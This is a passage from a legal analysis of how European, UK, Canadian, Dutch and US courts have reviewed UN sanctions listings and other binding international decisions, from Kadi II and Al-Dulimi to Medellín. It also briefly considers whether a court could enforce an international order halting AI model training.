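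Kadi was a founding trustee of the Muwafaq Foundation. According to the summary, the foundation had operated under the umbrella of Makhtab al-Khidamat, a predecessor of Al-Qaeda that bin Laden co-founded, and had joined Al-Qaeda after Makhtab al-Khidamat dissolved in June 2001. Kadi admitted that he was a founding trustee and had taken part in strategic decisions, but he denied any role in daily management or any link with Makhtab al-Khidamat. He supplied the foundation's constitution and trust deed to show that its purposes were charitable, mainly famine relief, and other documents to show that it had stopped operating by 1998.

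The Commission replied that an organisation could cease its activities but still exist as a legal entity and join Al-Qaeda. That possibility is not evidence that the foundation did so. The judges found the allegation specific enough, but no one had produced evidence of the foundation's links to terrorism. Without those links, Kadi's position in the foundation could not justify freezing his funds.

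In 1992 Kadi hired Shafiq Al-Ayadi to head the foundation's European offices, on the recommendation of Wa'el Julaidan, who had fought alongside bin Laden in Afghanistan. The committee described Al-Ayadi as a leader of the Tunisian Islamic Front who was working under agreements with bin Laden. Kadi admitted the appointment. He said that the European offices helped refugees from Bosnia and Croatia, that Julaidan had worked with him on a training project for refugees, and that Julaidan had recommended Al-Ayadi for his humanitarian experience. He also said that he had no reason in 1992 to suspect either man. The UN listed Al-Ayadi only in October 2001 and Julaidan in September 2002. The Commission answered that the three men had acted together or belonged to one network, so it didn't matter what Kadi had known.

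This was the committee's strongest allegation, because the central fact was undisputed. The judges thought the material could conceivably have justified the original EU listing in 2002. By 2008, however, the appointment was sixteen years old, and without further support it could not justify keeping him on the list. An authority that renews a freeze for years therefore needs newer evidence.

**The statement about Bosnia.** According to the summary, Talad Fuad Kassem, the leader of the militant group Al-Gama'at Al-Islamiya, said in 1995 that the foundation had given logistical and financial support to a battalion of foreign fighters in Bosnia. Kadi said that he did not know Kassem and had never supported him or the fighters. The Commission replied that it was irrelevant whether he knew Kassem, and that the statement partly corroborated the other allegations. But the Commission gave the judges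 no information to check whether the statement was accurate or decide how much weight it deserved, so the allegation failed even though Kadi could offer little more than a denial.

The committee alleged that people may have met at Depositna Banka in Sarajevo to plan an attack on a US facility in Saudi Arabia. Kadi was a major shareholder in the bank, and Al-Ayadi held his shares as nominee. Unlike the General Court, the Court of Justice accepted the words "may have", because a listing can rest on suspicion. Kadi said that he had invested for commercial reasons, expecting Bosnia to recover after the 1995 peace agreement, and had used a Bosnian nominee to comply with local law. Auditors' reports and a financial analyst working for a Swiss magistrate had found no sign that the bank financed terrorism. Kadi also argued that the Saudi authorities had never questioned him, as they would have if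 they had suspected such a plot. As before, the Commission spoke of partial corroboration but produced no evidence.

None of the allegations could therefore justify the freeze. The judges found that the EU had not supported its case against Kadi, not that he had no links to terrorism. Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* compares him in its title to the accused man in Kafka's novel. The judgment came nine months after the UN had removed him from its list.

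### Missing evidence as a gap in proof

The Court of Justice upheld the 2010 result but held that the General Court had made two legal errors. One was dismissing the allegations collectively as vague instead of examining each separately. The Court of Justice found four of the five specific enough.

The General Court's more important error concerned evidence that the EU had never possessed. The court had treated the failure to disclose this evidence to Kadi and the judges as a breach of his rights in itself, even though it had refused his request for a disclosure order because the Commission did not have the evidence. The European Court of Justice held that an authority does not violate anyone's rights merely by failing to hand over evidence that only the sanctions committee or a UN member holds. The missing evidence matters later, when the judges decide whether the reasons for the listing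 are proved. They set aside any reason that the evidence before them does not support.

The two approaches led to the same result for Kadi, but the difference could decide other listed people's cases. Under the General Court's reasoning, almost every UN listing could have been annulled, because the committee routinely withholds the underlying evidence. Since 2013, the EU can defend a listing without seeing the UN's file if it has other support, such as a criminal conviction, public documents or the person's own admissions. Kadi's admission about Al-Ayadi might have been enough if the EU had relied on it much earlier.

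The approach leaves some doubt about the burden of proof. The judges placed it on the authority, but they found the evidence lacking "in the face of detailed rebuttals" from Kadi. It is unclear how they would treat a listed person who had no lawyers, auditors' reports or trust deeds and did not reply. They would still need some basis for finding a reason substantiated, but a specific allegation that nobody contests may look stronger than it is.

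### Later cases

The EU's version of the UN list remained in force under this test. In October 2015 the General Court of the European Union dismissed an action by Al-Bashir Mohammed Al-Faqih, two other people living in Birmingham and Manchester, and the Sanabel Relief Agency, a Birmingham company (*Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)*, 2015). They had eventually come off the list. According to European Sanctions' *EU court rejects post Kadi (2) terrorist sanctions challenge* (2015), the judges held that the Commission had met its duty to assess the evidence independently. It had sent the applicants the summaries of reasons and had assessed both their responses and the UN's reasons. In Kadi's case the Commission had outwardly taken the same steps but had never considered disagreeing with the committee.

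In December 2016, the General Court of the European Union rejected a challenge by Mohammed Al-Ghabra, a London man, to the asset freeze that followed his UN listing. According to the judgment, *Al-Ghabra v Commission* (2016), the UN had listed him on 12 December 2006 at the request of the United Kingdom. Courthouse News reported that he challenged the freeze before the Commission in 2009 and that the Commission took four years to decide to keep him on the list. The judges held that his challenge to the original listing was too late and that the reasons for keeping him on the list were detailed enough. They found no failure to meet the 2013 standards, according to European Sanctions' *EU Court rejects Al-Ghabra’s annulment application* (2016). They agreed that the review had taken unreasonably long but held that the delay had not harmed his defence.

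That last point is hard on listed people. Al-Ghabra's assets stayed frozen for the four years, and the Commission faced no consequence for the delay. The test requires the authority to re-examine its reasons, but as applied here it gave little incentive to do so quickly.

The Security Council put Aisha Qadhafi, a daughter of the former Libyan ruler, on its Libya list in February 2011, during the uprising against her father. In April 2021 the General Court annulled the decisions that had kept her on the EU's Libya list in 2017 and 2020, because the EU Council had not shown why reasons dating from the conflict still justified the restrictions. The Court of Justice had made the same point in 2013 about Kadi's appointment of Al-Ayadi.

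A few months after the Kadi judgment, the Court of Justice also applied the 2013 test outside the terrorism lists, in the case of Kala Naft, an Iranian company that the EU had listed under its sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. CEJE (2013), the European law centre at the University of Geneva, reported that the court repeated the requirement of at least one detailed and substantiated reason. The court then set aside a General Court judgment that had favoured the company but overlooked changes to the EU's rules after a Security Council resolution on Iran. How much the authority must prove depends on the listing criteria. For example, it has to prove much less under a rule that covers anyone who supports an industry than under one that covers only people who finance terrorism.

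### Can the EU obtain another state's intelligence?

The governments' most practical objection was that the 2013 test requires the EU to prove claims when only another state has the evidence. The proposing state usually gives its statement of case in confidence, and the committee does not have to share it with the EU. After the 2010 ruling, the EU Council's lawyers pointed out in *Judgment of the EU General Court in Case T-85/09 KADI II* (2010) that the judges had not addressed how the ruling would affect the EU's relations with other countries or the committee.

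Bot feared that the pressure would make both listing and delisting decisions worse. States had only recently begun, with difficulty, to give the committee better information, and Bot argued that they might stop if the committee in effect had to pass it on to the EU. This is plausible for intelligence from a secret source. An agency already takes a risk by sharing it with the fourteen other governments on the committee, and the risk would grow if EU officials and judges saw it too. But the same argument could be made against almost any outside check on a listing, including the Ombudsperson's, which Bot admired.

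The Court of Justice expected the EU authority to ask the UN sanctions committee for more information when it needed it. The Court based this on a treaty provision on cooperation between the EU and the UN, and left the authority to judge case by case whether it needed the committee's help. Kadi's lawyers had pointed out that the Commission never tried to get a more detailed account of the facts, even after he requested one. If the committee had refused, the Commission could at least have shown that it was unable to get the information.

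Asking won't always work, since neither the committee nor the proposing state has to agree. The EU's chances are probably better when the proposing state is a member, as the United Kingdom was both when it proposed Al-Ghabra's listing and when the Commission reviewed his case. The EU cannot legally compel the United States, Russia or China to disclose evidence. If they refuse, it has to rely on what it can find itself, which is easier because the 2013 judgment requires only one substantiated reason. A proposing state that wants its listing to survive review in the EU courts could also include a reason that it can support with evidence it is willing to release.

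If the state refuses and there is no public evidence, member states face the conflict of duties that the three-month delay had postponed in 2008. The governments complained that this would put them in an impossible position, and the judges offered no solution. Member states never had to choose in Kadi's case, because by July 2013 the UN no longer required anyone to freeze his money.

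## How have human rights bodies and other national courts dealt with UN listings?

The EU courts annulled Kadi's freeze by relying on the autonomy of EU law, which is harder for other courts to do. The European Court of Human Rights applies a treaty that belongs to general international law, so it cannot easily avoid Article 103 of the UN Charter, which gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties. A national court gives orders to the same government that owes the duty to the UN. Both kinds of court have therefore looked for ways to protect listed people without denying the Charter's priority. The legal scholar Erika de Wet, in *From Kadi to Nada*, calls the European Court of Human Rights' method "harmonious interpretation", or reading two international obligations so that a state can meet both.

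A judgment puts a state in breach of its UN duties only if it stops the state from doing something the Security Council required. So it matters whether the judges object to the UN's requirement or to something the government chose to do.

### Reading the resolution narrowly

The easiest cases are those in which a government overstates what the UN requires. Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen born in Sudan, went there in 2003 to visit his sick mother. The Sudanese authorities detained him twice, and he said they tortured him. In July 2006 the sanctions committee put him on the Al-Qaida list. From April 2008 he lived in the Canadian embassy in Khartoum, because Canada would not give him a passport to fly home.

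The Canadian government relied partly on the UN travel ban to justify not bringing Abdelrazik home. The ban does not oblige any state to refuse entry to its own citizens, but the government argued that his flight would pass through other countries' airspace, where the ban did apply. In June 2009 Justice Zinn of Canada's Federal Court rejected this argument. He pointed out that, on the government's reading, a listed Canadian could come home only if he was already standing at the border. He held that Canada had breached Abdelrazik's constitutional right to enter the country and ordered the government to bring him back within 30 days. Abdelrazik returned that month. His assets stayed frozen until the UN sanctions committee delisted him in November 2011.

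Justice Zinn also described the UN regime as a denial of basic legal remedies, but his order did not depend on that criticism. Canada could bring a citizen home without breaching any UN duty, because the resolution expressly allowed it.

In 2011 the Strasbourg court made it a general rule to read Security Council resolutions narrowly, in a case about detention rather than a listing. British forces in Iraq had held Hilal Al-Jedda, who had Iraqi and British nationality, for more than three years without charge before releasing him in 2007. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had ruled that the Council's resolution on Iraq prevailed over his right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Strasbourg judges disagreed by sixteen votes to one. They presumed that the Council does not intend to make states breach fundamental human rights, and said they would expect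 clear and explicit language if it did. The resolution authorised Britain to take measures for Iraq's security but did not require indefinite detention without charge, so Britain's obligations did not conflict, and Article 103 did not apply. The court awarded Al-Jedda €25,000.

Youssef Nada's case tested the presumption on a much more specific resolution. Nada, an elderly businessman, lived in Campione d'Italia, a small Italian enclave in Switzerland. The committee listed him in November 2001, and a resolution adopted two months later required states to keep listed people from entering or crossing their territory. Once Switzerland enforced the ban, he could not reach the rest of Italy, even for family weddings and funerals. Swiss investigators dropped their case against him in 2005, but in November 2007 the Swiss Federal Court, the country's highest, held that it could not review his listing.

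In September 2012 the Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber ruled unanimously for him. The judges accepted that this resolution expressly required something that might breach human rights, so the presumption did not help him. But they found that Switzerland had some latitude, "admittedly limited but nevertheless real", in how it applied the ban. The ban exempted travel needed for a judicial process, and the resolution called on states to strengthen their measures "where appropriate". Switzerland therefore had to show that it had at least tried to adapt the sanctions to his situation. The judges found that it had not done enough, and that it had breached his rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy.

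The text partly supports this reading, because the sanctions committee could also approve entry or transit case by case, and Switzerland could have pressed it for a wider exemption without defying the UN. But Nada had already been off the list for three years by the time of the judgment, so the ruling in his favor came too late to free him from the restrictions.

### Al-Dulimi and the duty to check for arbitrariness

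Resolution 1483, which the Security Council adopted in May 2003 after the invasion of Iraq, left states much less discretion. It required them to freeze the assets of senior officials of Saddam Hussein's government and transfer them "immediately" to a fund for rebuilding the country. Listed people therefore lost their money permanently, whereas Kadi's assets were only frozen.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2013) describes how UN listings affected assets at a Swiss bank. In April 2004 a separate sanctions committee for Iraq listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi, whom the Security Council identified as the former head of finance of the Iraqi secret services, and Montana Management, a Panamanian company he ran. Switzerland added both to its own list sixteen days later. Al-Dulimi asked the committee to remove him, and the Swiss government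 supported the request. When the committee asked for documents, he asked to give evidence in person. He heard nothing, so in September 2005 he told Switzerland to proceed with the confiscation procedure. In November 2006 the Swiss economics department ordered the confiscation of about 270 million Swiss francs, nearly all of it the company's.

The Swiss Federal Court upheld the orders in January 2008. It checked only that the two names were on the UN list and that the assets belonged to them. It reasoned that Charter duties prevail over human rights treaties unless a rule of jus cogens is at stake, and that the right to a fair hearing is not such a rule. For this it relied partly on the 2005 judgment against Kadi, which the Court of Justice overturned eight months later. The Federal Court thought that it could not examine the listing, because Resolution 1483 specified both the measures and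 the people, and a review would deprive the Security Council's decisions of effect. It did give Al-Dulimi a final short period to apply for delisting under the UN's new procedure, but the committee rejected that application in January 2009.

The same court was willing to review sanctions that Switzerland had chosen for itself. In 2013 it examined the merits of a complaint by a man whom Switzerland, following the EU's example, had listed for his closeness to the Syrian government. In 2014 it did the same for a man connected to the former Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak. Both men lost, but they got the hearing on the merits that Al-Dulimi was denied.

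#### Two routes to the same result

In November 2013, a chamber of the Strasbourg court ruled for Al-Dulimi by four votes to three. It accepted that the resolution left Switzerland no discretion, but found that the UN did not give listed people protection comparable to the Convention's. It therefore examined the Swiss courts' refusal to review the confiscation. The chamber held that the refusal had a legitimate aim but was disproportionate, because the applicants had been unable to challenge the confiscation for years.

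Switzerland asked for a rehearing, and France and the United Kingdom supported it. In *Case of Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found the same violation by fifteen votes to two, but for different reasons.

The governments first argued that Switzerland had acted as a kind of agent of the UN, so the complaint was really against the Security Council. The judges unanimously rejected this because Swiss officials had issued the confiscation orders, and a state is responsible under the Convention for everything its authorities do, even when international law requires it.

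On the merits, the majority returned to the presumption from Al-Jedda's case. It said the only issue was access to a court, not whether the confiscation itself was compatible with the Convention. Because Resolution 1483 did not explicitly prevent Swiss courts from reviewing the measures Switzerland took to carry it out, the majority read it as authorising enough scrutiny to avoid arbitrariness. On that reading, Switzerland could obey both the UN and the Convention, so the judges did not have to rule on Article 103 or compare the UN's protection of rights with their own.

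They then explained what Swiss judges should have done:

- A listed person must have a genuine opportunity to submit evidence to a court that the listing is arbitrary.
- If the person makes a "substantiated and tenable" allegation, the court must be able to obtain sufficiently precise information to examine it, confidentially if necessary.
- If the court cannot obtain that information, especially over a long period, this is a strong indication that the listing is arbitrary.
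- A state that gives effect to a listing without ensuring, or being able to ensure, that it is not arbitrary breaches the right to a fair hearing.

The majority accepted that the Swiss court could not judge whether confiscation was a good policy, because that choice belonged to the Security Council.

The Strasbourg court's test is lighter than the one the EU courts set in 2013, which requires at least one substantiated reason for a listing. Strasbourg requires only that a judge can rule out arbitrariness, a standard it chose expressly to balance human rights against peace and security. In practice the two tests may lead to similar results, because a judge who has no information about a listing can't easily say that it is not arbitrary. The Strasbourg judges left open when the check must take place. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, who agreed that there was a violation, complained that the majority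 did not say whether Switzerland should have carried out the check before adding the names to its list in 2004 or before ordering confiscation in 2006.

Al-Dulimi never explained why he should not have been on the list, but he still won the right to make that case in court. The majority thought the omission made no difference, because the Swiss authorities had not relied on it when they refused to examine his complaints. This reasoning is fair to Al-Dulimi, since the Swiss court would not have considered such an argument anyway.

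#### The dissents

The judges found a violation by fifteen votes to two, but De Koker (2016), then a doctoral researcher at Ghent University, notes that six of the fifteen reached that result by other reasoning. Most of those six did not accept the majority's reading that the resolution and the Convention were compatible. De Koker also finds that reading unconvincing, because the Security Council wanted a fast and uniform procedure and even a limited review slows it down. He thinks the majority chose it because admitting a conflict would have left two worse options, giving way to the Security Council or placing the Convention outside the international legal order.

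Judge Nussberger, dissenting, wrote more bluntly that the majority had "tried to resolve a conflict by denying its very existence". She thought the presumption was convincing in Al-Jedda's case, where the resolution was vague, and arguable in Nada's, where it had exceptions. Here the Council had ordered states to freeze assets "without delay" and transfer them "immediately", which left little time for a trial. In the earlier cases the court had asked whether the Council had clearly ordered the measure, and here it clearly had. The majority now asked whether the Council had also clearly excluded judicial review, which Nussberger considered a completely different approach. She appears to be right. Resolutions seldom mention courts, so under the majority's test almost none will conflict with the right to a hearing.

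She also argued that the majority had protected only part of the right to a court, which under the Strasbourg court's own case law includes having a judgment carried out. If a Swiss court found the listing arbitrary and Switzerland obeyed the ruling, the transfer to Iraq would never happen and Switzerland would permanently breach its duty to the UN. If Switzerland ignored the ruling, the hearing would have been pointless. The majority did not address this problem.

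Switzerland also argued, and Nussberger agreed, that if the UN's immunity could justify leaving the Srebrenica relatives without a court, the priority of Charter duties could justify the same for Al-Dulimi. The cases differ in that the relatives were suing the UN itself, while Al-Dulimi was contesting a Swiss order. But the Strasbourg court had upheld the immunity to keep national courts from interfering with the Security Council's work, and a Swiss court that stopped the transfer would also interfere with it.

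Judge Ziemele dissented on a narrower point. According to De Koker, she accepted the arbitrariness test but thought the Swiss court's review had already satisfied it. She also feared that if courts everywhere followed the judgment and scrutinised what the Security Council imposes on states, it would be "the beginning of the end" for parts of global governance.

#### What happened to the money

The judgment did not release any of the assets. In March 2009 Switzerland had suspended the confiscation until the European Court of Human Rights ruled and, if that court found a violation, until the Federal Court had decided any request to reopen the case. In December 2013 the Swiss authorities ordered the confiscation of further assets in Al-Dulimi's name on similar terms, and a Swiss court suspended his appeal while the Grand Chamber considered the case. The European Court awarded him no damages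 because he had not yet lost the money and any loss was hypothetical. The Federal Office of Justice, in *Switzerland breached European Convention in Al-Dulimi case* (2016), acknowledged the judgment "with interest" and called it final. Al-Dulimi could then ask the Federal Court to reopen its 2008 judgments.

Nussberger foresaw three possible outcomes and thought none would help. The Federal Court might examine the listing but treat Switzerland as bound by the UN whatever it found. It might refuse to carry out an arbitrary listing, which would cause serious tension with the UN. Or it might get no information from the committee and be unable to decide. By 2016, thirteen years after the Security Council had ordered the immediate transfer of such funds, neither Al-Dulimi nor the Iraqi people had the money. Switzerland had already missed the UN's deadline on any ordinary reading of "immediately",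 so the narrow reading did little to preserve the UN duty in practice.

### Finding that ministers lacked the power to act

In *Ahmed v HM Treasury*, the UK courts found a way to quash a freeze by asking whether Parliament had given ministers the power to impose it, without interpreting the resolution or relying on the Convention. The case reached the Supreme Court soon after the court opened in 2009 and concerned two kinds of government order, both made under the United Nations Act 1946.

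One order gave effect to the 2001 resolution that leaves states to identify terrorists themselves. It allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The other order automatically froze the assets of everyone on the UN's Al-Qaida and Taliban list. Mohammed Al-Ghabra, who later lost his case in the EU courts, and Hany Youssef, whom the UN had listed at Egypt's request, challenged the automatic freeze. It was a crime to pay a listed person, or to pay for anything on their behalf, without a licence. Lord Hope noted that this affected even a listed person's ability to travel by bus or train.

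In *Youssef v SSFACDA*, a later High Court judgment, Garnham (2021) recounts how the lower courts had tried to save the automatic freeze. The Court of Appeal said in 2008 that a British court could review the merits of a listing. If the court found the listing unjustified, the government would have to support delisting at the UN, but the freeze would continue until the committee agreed. When Youssef's case came up in 2009, Mr Justice Owen doubted that such a review would help him, because Britain had not nominated him and might not know most of the facts behind his listing. Other committee members could also keep him on the list whatever Britain said. Owen ruled that the government had no power to make the order.

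In January 2010 the Supreme Court agreed. The claimants could not succeed under human rights law, because British courts then followed the House of Lords' view that Charter duties prevailed over the Convention. The justices relied instead on the judge-made common law, under which general words in a statute do not authorise ministers to override fundamental rights such as access to a court. As an earlier judgment put it, "Parliament must squarely confront what it is doing and accept the political cost". The 1946 Act allowed ministers to do whatever was "necessary or expedient" to carry out the Security Council's measures, but it did not mention removing anyone's access to a court.

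Lord Hope held that Al-Ghabra needed a way to have the listing itself reviewed. Al-Ghabra could already challenge the Treasury's decision to treat him as listed, but that challenge would fail because he was undeniably on the list. The court quashed the key provision of the automatic freeze and the order on suspected terrorists, which froze assets on the basis of suspicion even though the UN resolution did not require this.

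Lord Brown dissented on the automatic freeze. He thought Parliament had passed the 1946 Act precisely so that ministers could carry out specific instructions from the Security Council, such as a freeze on named people. His reading fits the purpose of the Act. But in 1946 the Council had never ordered states to freeze an individual's assets, so Parliament is unlikely to have considered and accepted what such an order would do to a person's rights.

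In February 2010 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to suspend its ruling while Parliament legislated. Within days Parliament passed a temporary act reviving the freezes on Britain's own terrorist suspects. In December it replaced that act with a permanent one, which required more than suspicion for lasting freezes and gave people a right of appeal to a court. Parliament did not need to restore the freezes on people on the UN list, because the EU regulation already covered them. Britain relied on that regulation, and the assets of Al-Ghabra and Youssef remained frozen.

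Their victory still had some value, because until the end of 2020 the freeze on their assets depended on an EU regulation that the EU courts would review in full. The regulation also kept Britain in compliance with its UN duty. Without it, quashing the order would have put Britain in breach until Parliament acted. This technique leaves the final decision with the legislature, which can remove the protection by stating clearly enough that it intends to.

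### Reviewing the state's own part in the listing

Governments often take part in a UN listing before they carry it out. They may propose the name, support another state's proposal or refuse to ask for delisting, and these acts can breach rights even if the state has no choice about the asset freeze that follows.

Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, a married couple in Belgium, worked for a charity that was the European branch of an American foundation on the UN list. In November 2002, two months after opening a criminal investigation into them, Belgium gave their names to the sanctions committee, which listed them in January 2003. In 2005 a Brussels court ordered the Belgian government to request their delisting, and the investigation ended later that year without charges. Belgium asked the committee to remove them, but other members did not agree.

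The couple complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee can find that a state has breached the Covenant, but its findings are not legally binding as a court's judgment is. In October 2008 it held that it could not review the Security Council's decisions but could examine what Belgium had done. It found that the travel ban had restricted the couple's freedom of movement and that the publication of their names had damaged their reputations. It held Belgium responsible for both because Belgium had put the names forward before its own investigation had produced any result. The Committee found no breach of the right to a fair hearing, since the Brussels court had given the couple a remedy as far as its powers allowed. It asked Belgium to compensate them and to do all it could to get them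 off the list. The sanctions committee removed them in July 2009.

Some members disagreed. Ruth Wedgwood argued that the couple's real complaint was about the Security Council, not Belgium. Ivan Shearer objected that the majority treated the Covenant as equal to the UN Charter rather than subordinate to it. Sir Nigel Rodley agreed with the outcome but wanted firmer reasoning. He suggested presuming that the Security Council does not intend to violate human rights. The Strasbourg court took up this approach in Al-Jedda's case, as Judge Pinto de Albuquerque later pointed out.

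Wedgwood's objection is strong on the travel ban, because Belgium had to impose it once the couple were listed. It is weaker on the decision to submit their names, because no state has to send the committee an unproven suspicion. Ruling that Belgium should have waited does not require it to disobey the Security Council. The listing also limited the remedy, since Belgium could only ask for the couple's removal, which it had already been doing for three years.

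#### Youssef's challenge to the British vote

Youssef tried the same approach against Britain's part in his listing. Egypt had proposed him based on a military court's judgment, given in his absence, and British courts had held that findings from that trial deserved no weight because torture had tainted the evidence. Britain nevertheless lifted its hold on the proposal in 2005, based on a separate assessment by the Security Service, the UK's domestic intelligence agency, that did not rely on the Egyptian trial. Evidence in the case showed that committee members can support the same listing for different reasons, using material they do not share with each other. The published summary of reasons may therefore not reflect why some of them agreed.

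The Supreme Court dismissed Youssef's claim in January 2016. It held that the Foreign Secretary could support the listing, even though Egypt's evidence was tainted, because there were reasonable grounds to suspect that Youssef met the criteria. The ruling makes sense as a judgment on Britain's own vote. But it lets a person stay on a list for published reasons that no British court would accept, while the reasons that persuaded the voting states remain secret.

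By then Britain had changed its position on him at least once. In June 2009 it told the High Court that his listing was "no longer appropriate", and it spent about five years trying to have him removed, but one or more members of the committee refused. In February 2014 the UN Ombudsperson reported that his public statements and writings supported Al-Qaida and gave a reasonable and credible basis for keeping him on the list.

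#### The post-Brexit scheme

When the EU regulation stopped applying in Britain at the end of 2020, new regulations under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 again froze the assets of everyone on the UN list automatically. The Act lets a listed person ask the Foreign Secretary to use "best endeavours" to get their name removed from the list. If the minister refuses, the person can ask the High Court to review the refusal. The court can set it aside but cannot end the freeze.

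Youssef argued that this was essentially the arrangement the Supreme Court had found inadequate in 2010. Garnham rejected the argument in November 2021, because the 2010 ruling had rested on the lack of clear authority in the 1946 Act and Parliament had now legislated expressly. Garnham held that the 2018 scheme implicitly left listed people no other route to a court, so the common law no longer protected Youssef.

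The case therefore depended on whether the scheme met the Strasbourg court's test in Al-Dulimi. The judge held that the Convention requires only that a court can check a listing for arbitrariness, not that it can disapply a UN sanction. He took an arbitrary decision to mean one made without reason or evidence. A court reviewing the minister's refusal could look at everything the minister had seen, including secret material, and decide whether the minister could reasonably think that the UN's criteria were met. If it found the listing arbitrary, it could order the minister to seek delisting. Since only the Security Council can remove a name from its list, he considered this an effective remedy and the one that complied with international law.

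He is right that this keeps Britain within its UN duties, but his account of the remedy is too generous. Britain had already used its best endeavours for Youssef for five years and failed, so a court order to do so again might achieve nothing. The three Strasbourg cases he used to define "arbitrary" concerned complaints about domestic court decisions, so the Strasbourg judges were deferring to national judges who had heard the claimant. Youssef was asking for a court that could decide whether his freeze was justified. In Al-Dulimi, the European Court of Human Rights said that a state must ensure that a listing is not arbitrary before giving effect to it. The British scheme freezes the assets automatically and examines the listing only if the person later asks.

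Youssef's lawyers also pointed out that from 2010 to 2020 Britain had carried out its UN duty through an EU regulation that the EU courts could annul for a listed person. If giving courts that power breached the Charter, they argued, Britain and every other EU state had been in breach for a decade. The judge replied that the EU is not a member of the UN and that Britain had never conceded the point. This does not fully answer the argument, because Britain was a UN member throughout. A more convincing answer is that a power to annul causes no breach until a court uses it for someone who is still on the UN list.

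Garnham added that he would have refused Youssef a remedy anyway, because Youssef's general denials did not answer the Ombudsperson's findings. Youssef was still on the list sixteen years after the committee added him.

### Discrimination against Iranian students

The Dutch courts used anti-discrimination law against a UN measure that restricted what people could learn. In December 2006, the Security Council responded to Iran's nuclear programme by adopting Resolution 1737, which called on all states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its development of missiles for nuclear weapons. The resolution did not name any students, courses or universities.

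In 2008 the Netherlands amended its Iran sanctions rules to bar Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and specialised master's courses unless a minister granted an exemption. The rule applied regardless of a person's history or loyalties. A group of Iranians sued the state for discriminating by nationality. They won in the district court in The Hague in February 2010 and in the court of appeal in 2011, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected the state's final appeal on 14 December 2012.

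The state relied on Article 103 of the UN Charter. The Supreme Court held that the Charter did not require this particular ban, because the resolution let states choose how to keep such knowledge from reaching Iran. The state therefore needed an objective and reasonable justification under ordinary discrimination law for treating all Iranians differently. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was a legitimate aim, but the state had not shown that it needed a blanket rule to achieve it. Dutch ministers could no longer use the rule to exclude people.

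The courts distinguished between paying special attention to a group and excluding all its members. This answers the objection that any measure following the resolution would treat Iranian nationals differently, because the Security Council itself had singled them out. Dutch officials could still refuse a particular student whose course and circumstances created a real risk, or control everyone's access to the most sensitive subjects. Although the Netherlands lost its case, it could therefore still do everything the UN required.

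## Could a US court block or enforce a binding international decision?

International decisions seldom have any force of their own in US courts, even when they bind the United States as a country. Congress, or a president acting with valid authority, usually has to turn the decision into domestic law first. Until then, nobody can enforce it in court, and a company that objects to it has no American order to challenge. When Kadi sued in Luxembourg, by contrast, an EU regulation had already made his UN listing law across the EU, so the judges could rule on whether that regulation was valid.

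### Suits to enforce an international decision

In the early 1970s the Fouke Company, an American fur processor, wanted to import sealskins from Namibia, which South Africa was occupying unlawfully. A 1972 statute banned such imports unless the Commerce Department waived the ban, and its officials visited South Africa to gather information before deciding. But in 1971 the Security Council, with the United States voting in favour, had called on all states to avoid dealings with South Africa that might entrench its authority over Namibia. The State Department warned the Commerce Department that approving the imports would breach the country's international obligations. Charles Diggs, a member of Congress, and others sued to stop the Commerce Department's contacts with South Africa.

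The plaintiffs lost in *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges assumed that the Security Council resolution bound the United States, but held that it gave citizens no rights that a court could enforce without legislation. Its provisions were addressed to governments and concerned foreign relations, which judges traditionally leave to the executive. The judges also thought that diplomats should decide whether a dealing might "entrench" South African authority. They did not decide whether any Security Council resolution could be self-executing, meaning enforceable in court without legislation.

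A halt finding could be much more specific, such as a ban on training a named model above a stated amount of computation, which a judge could apply. But it would still be addressed to states, and under the reasoning in *Diggs* that would count against anyone trying to enforce it directly.

The leading Supreme Court case was brought by José Medellín, a Mexican national on death row in Texas for murder. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the United States had failed to tell Medellín and 50 other Mexican nationals of their treaty right to ask for help from their consulate, and that American courts had to reconsider their convictions and sentences. Texas procedural rules barred Medellín from raising the treaty violation so late. In 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that state courts would give effect to the ICJ's decision. Medellín relied on both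 the decision and the memorandum.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) was not enforceable in a Texas court. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the judgment bound the United States internationally, but a treaty is law in domestic courts only if it is self-executing or Congress has passed a statute to implement it. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions, which Roberts read as a promise of future action by the member's political branches. If a country doesn't comply, the other side can go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts thought automatic enforcement would take away the option of not complying, which the Senate had counted on keeping. Nobody had shown the Court a country that treated ICJ judgments as binding in its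 domestic courts.

The Court called the president's reasons for complying "plainly compelling" but held that he could not create domestic law alone. The Senate had approved the treaties on the understanding that they would have no automatic effect in court, so giving them that effect went against the implied will of Congress. He needed either a statute or a treaty, approved by two-thirds of the Senate, whose terms provided for domestic enforcement. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *International Law Experts Question Supreme Court Decision in Medellin Case*.

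Justice Breyer, dissenting, objected to making so much depend on the treaty's text. His objection is reasonable for older treaties, because countries give effect to treaties in different ways and the negotiators had little reason to settle the American method. It has less force for a future AI agreement, because the drafters would know the rule and could draft the text with it in mind.

*Medellín* did not decide the status of Security Council decisions. Under Article 25, members "agree to accept and carry out" these decisions, and a court that read "undertakes to comply" as a promise of future action would probably read this phrase the same way. *Medellín*'s argument about the veto is weaker here, because the Security Council can adopt a binding decision only if the United States does not veto it.

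The Court also gave examples of statutes that make international decisions enforceable in US courts, which the treaties before it had not done. One makes the financial part of certain investment awards enforceable as if a state court had given final judgment. That model would not fit a halt finding very well, because an order to stop training is much closer to a foreign judgment that orders someone to do or stop doing something than to an unpaid award. The Court noted that American courts do not generally enforce such judgments, even against private parties.

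### Can Congress let an international body make the rule?

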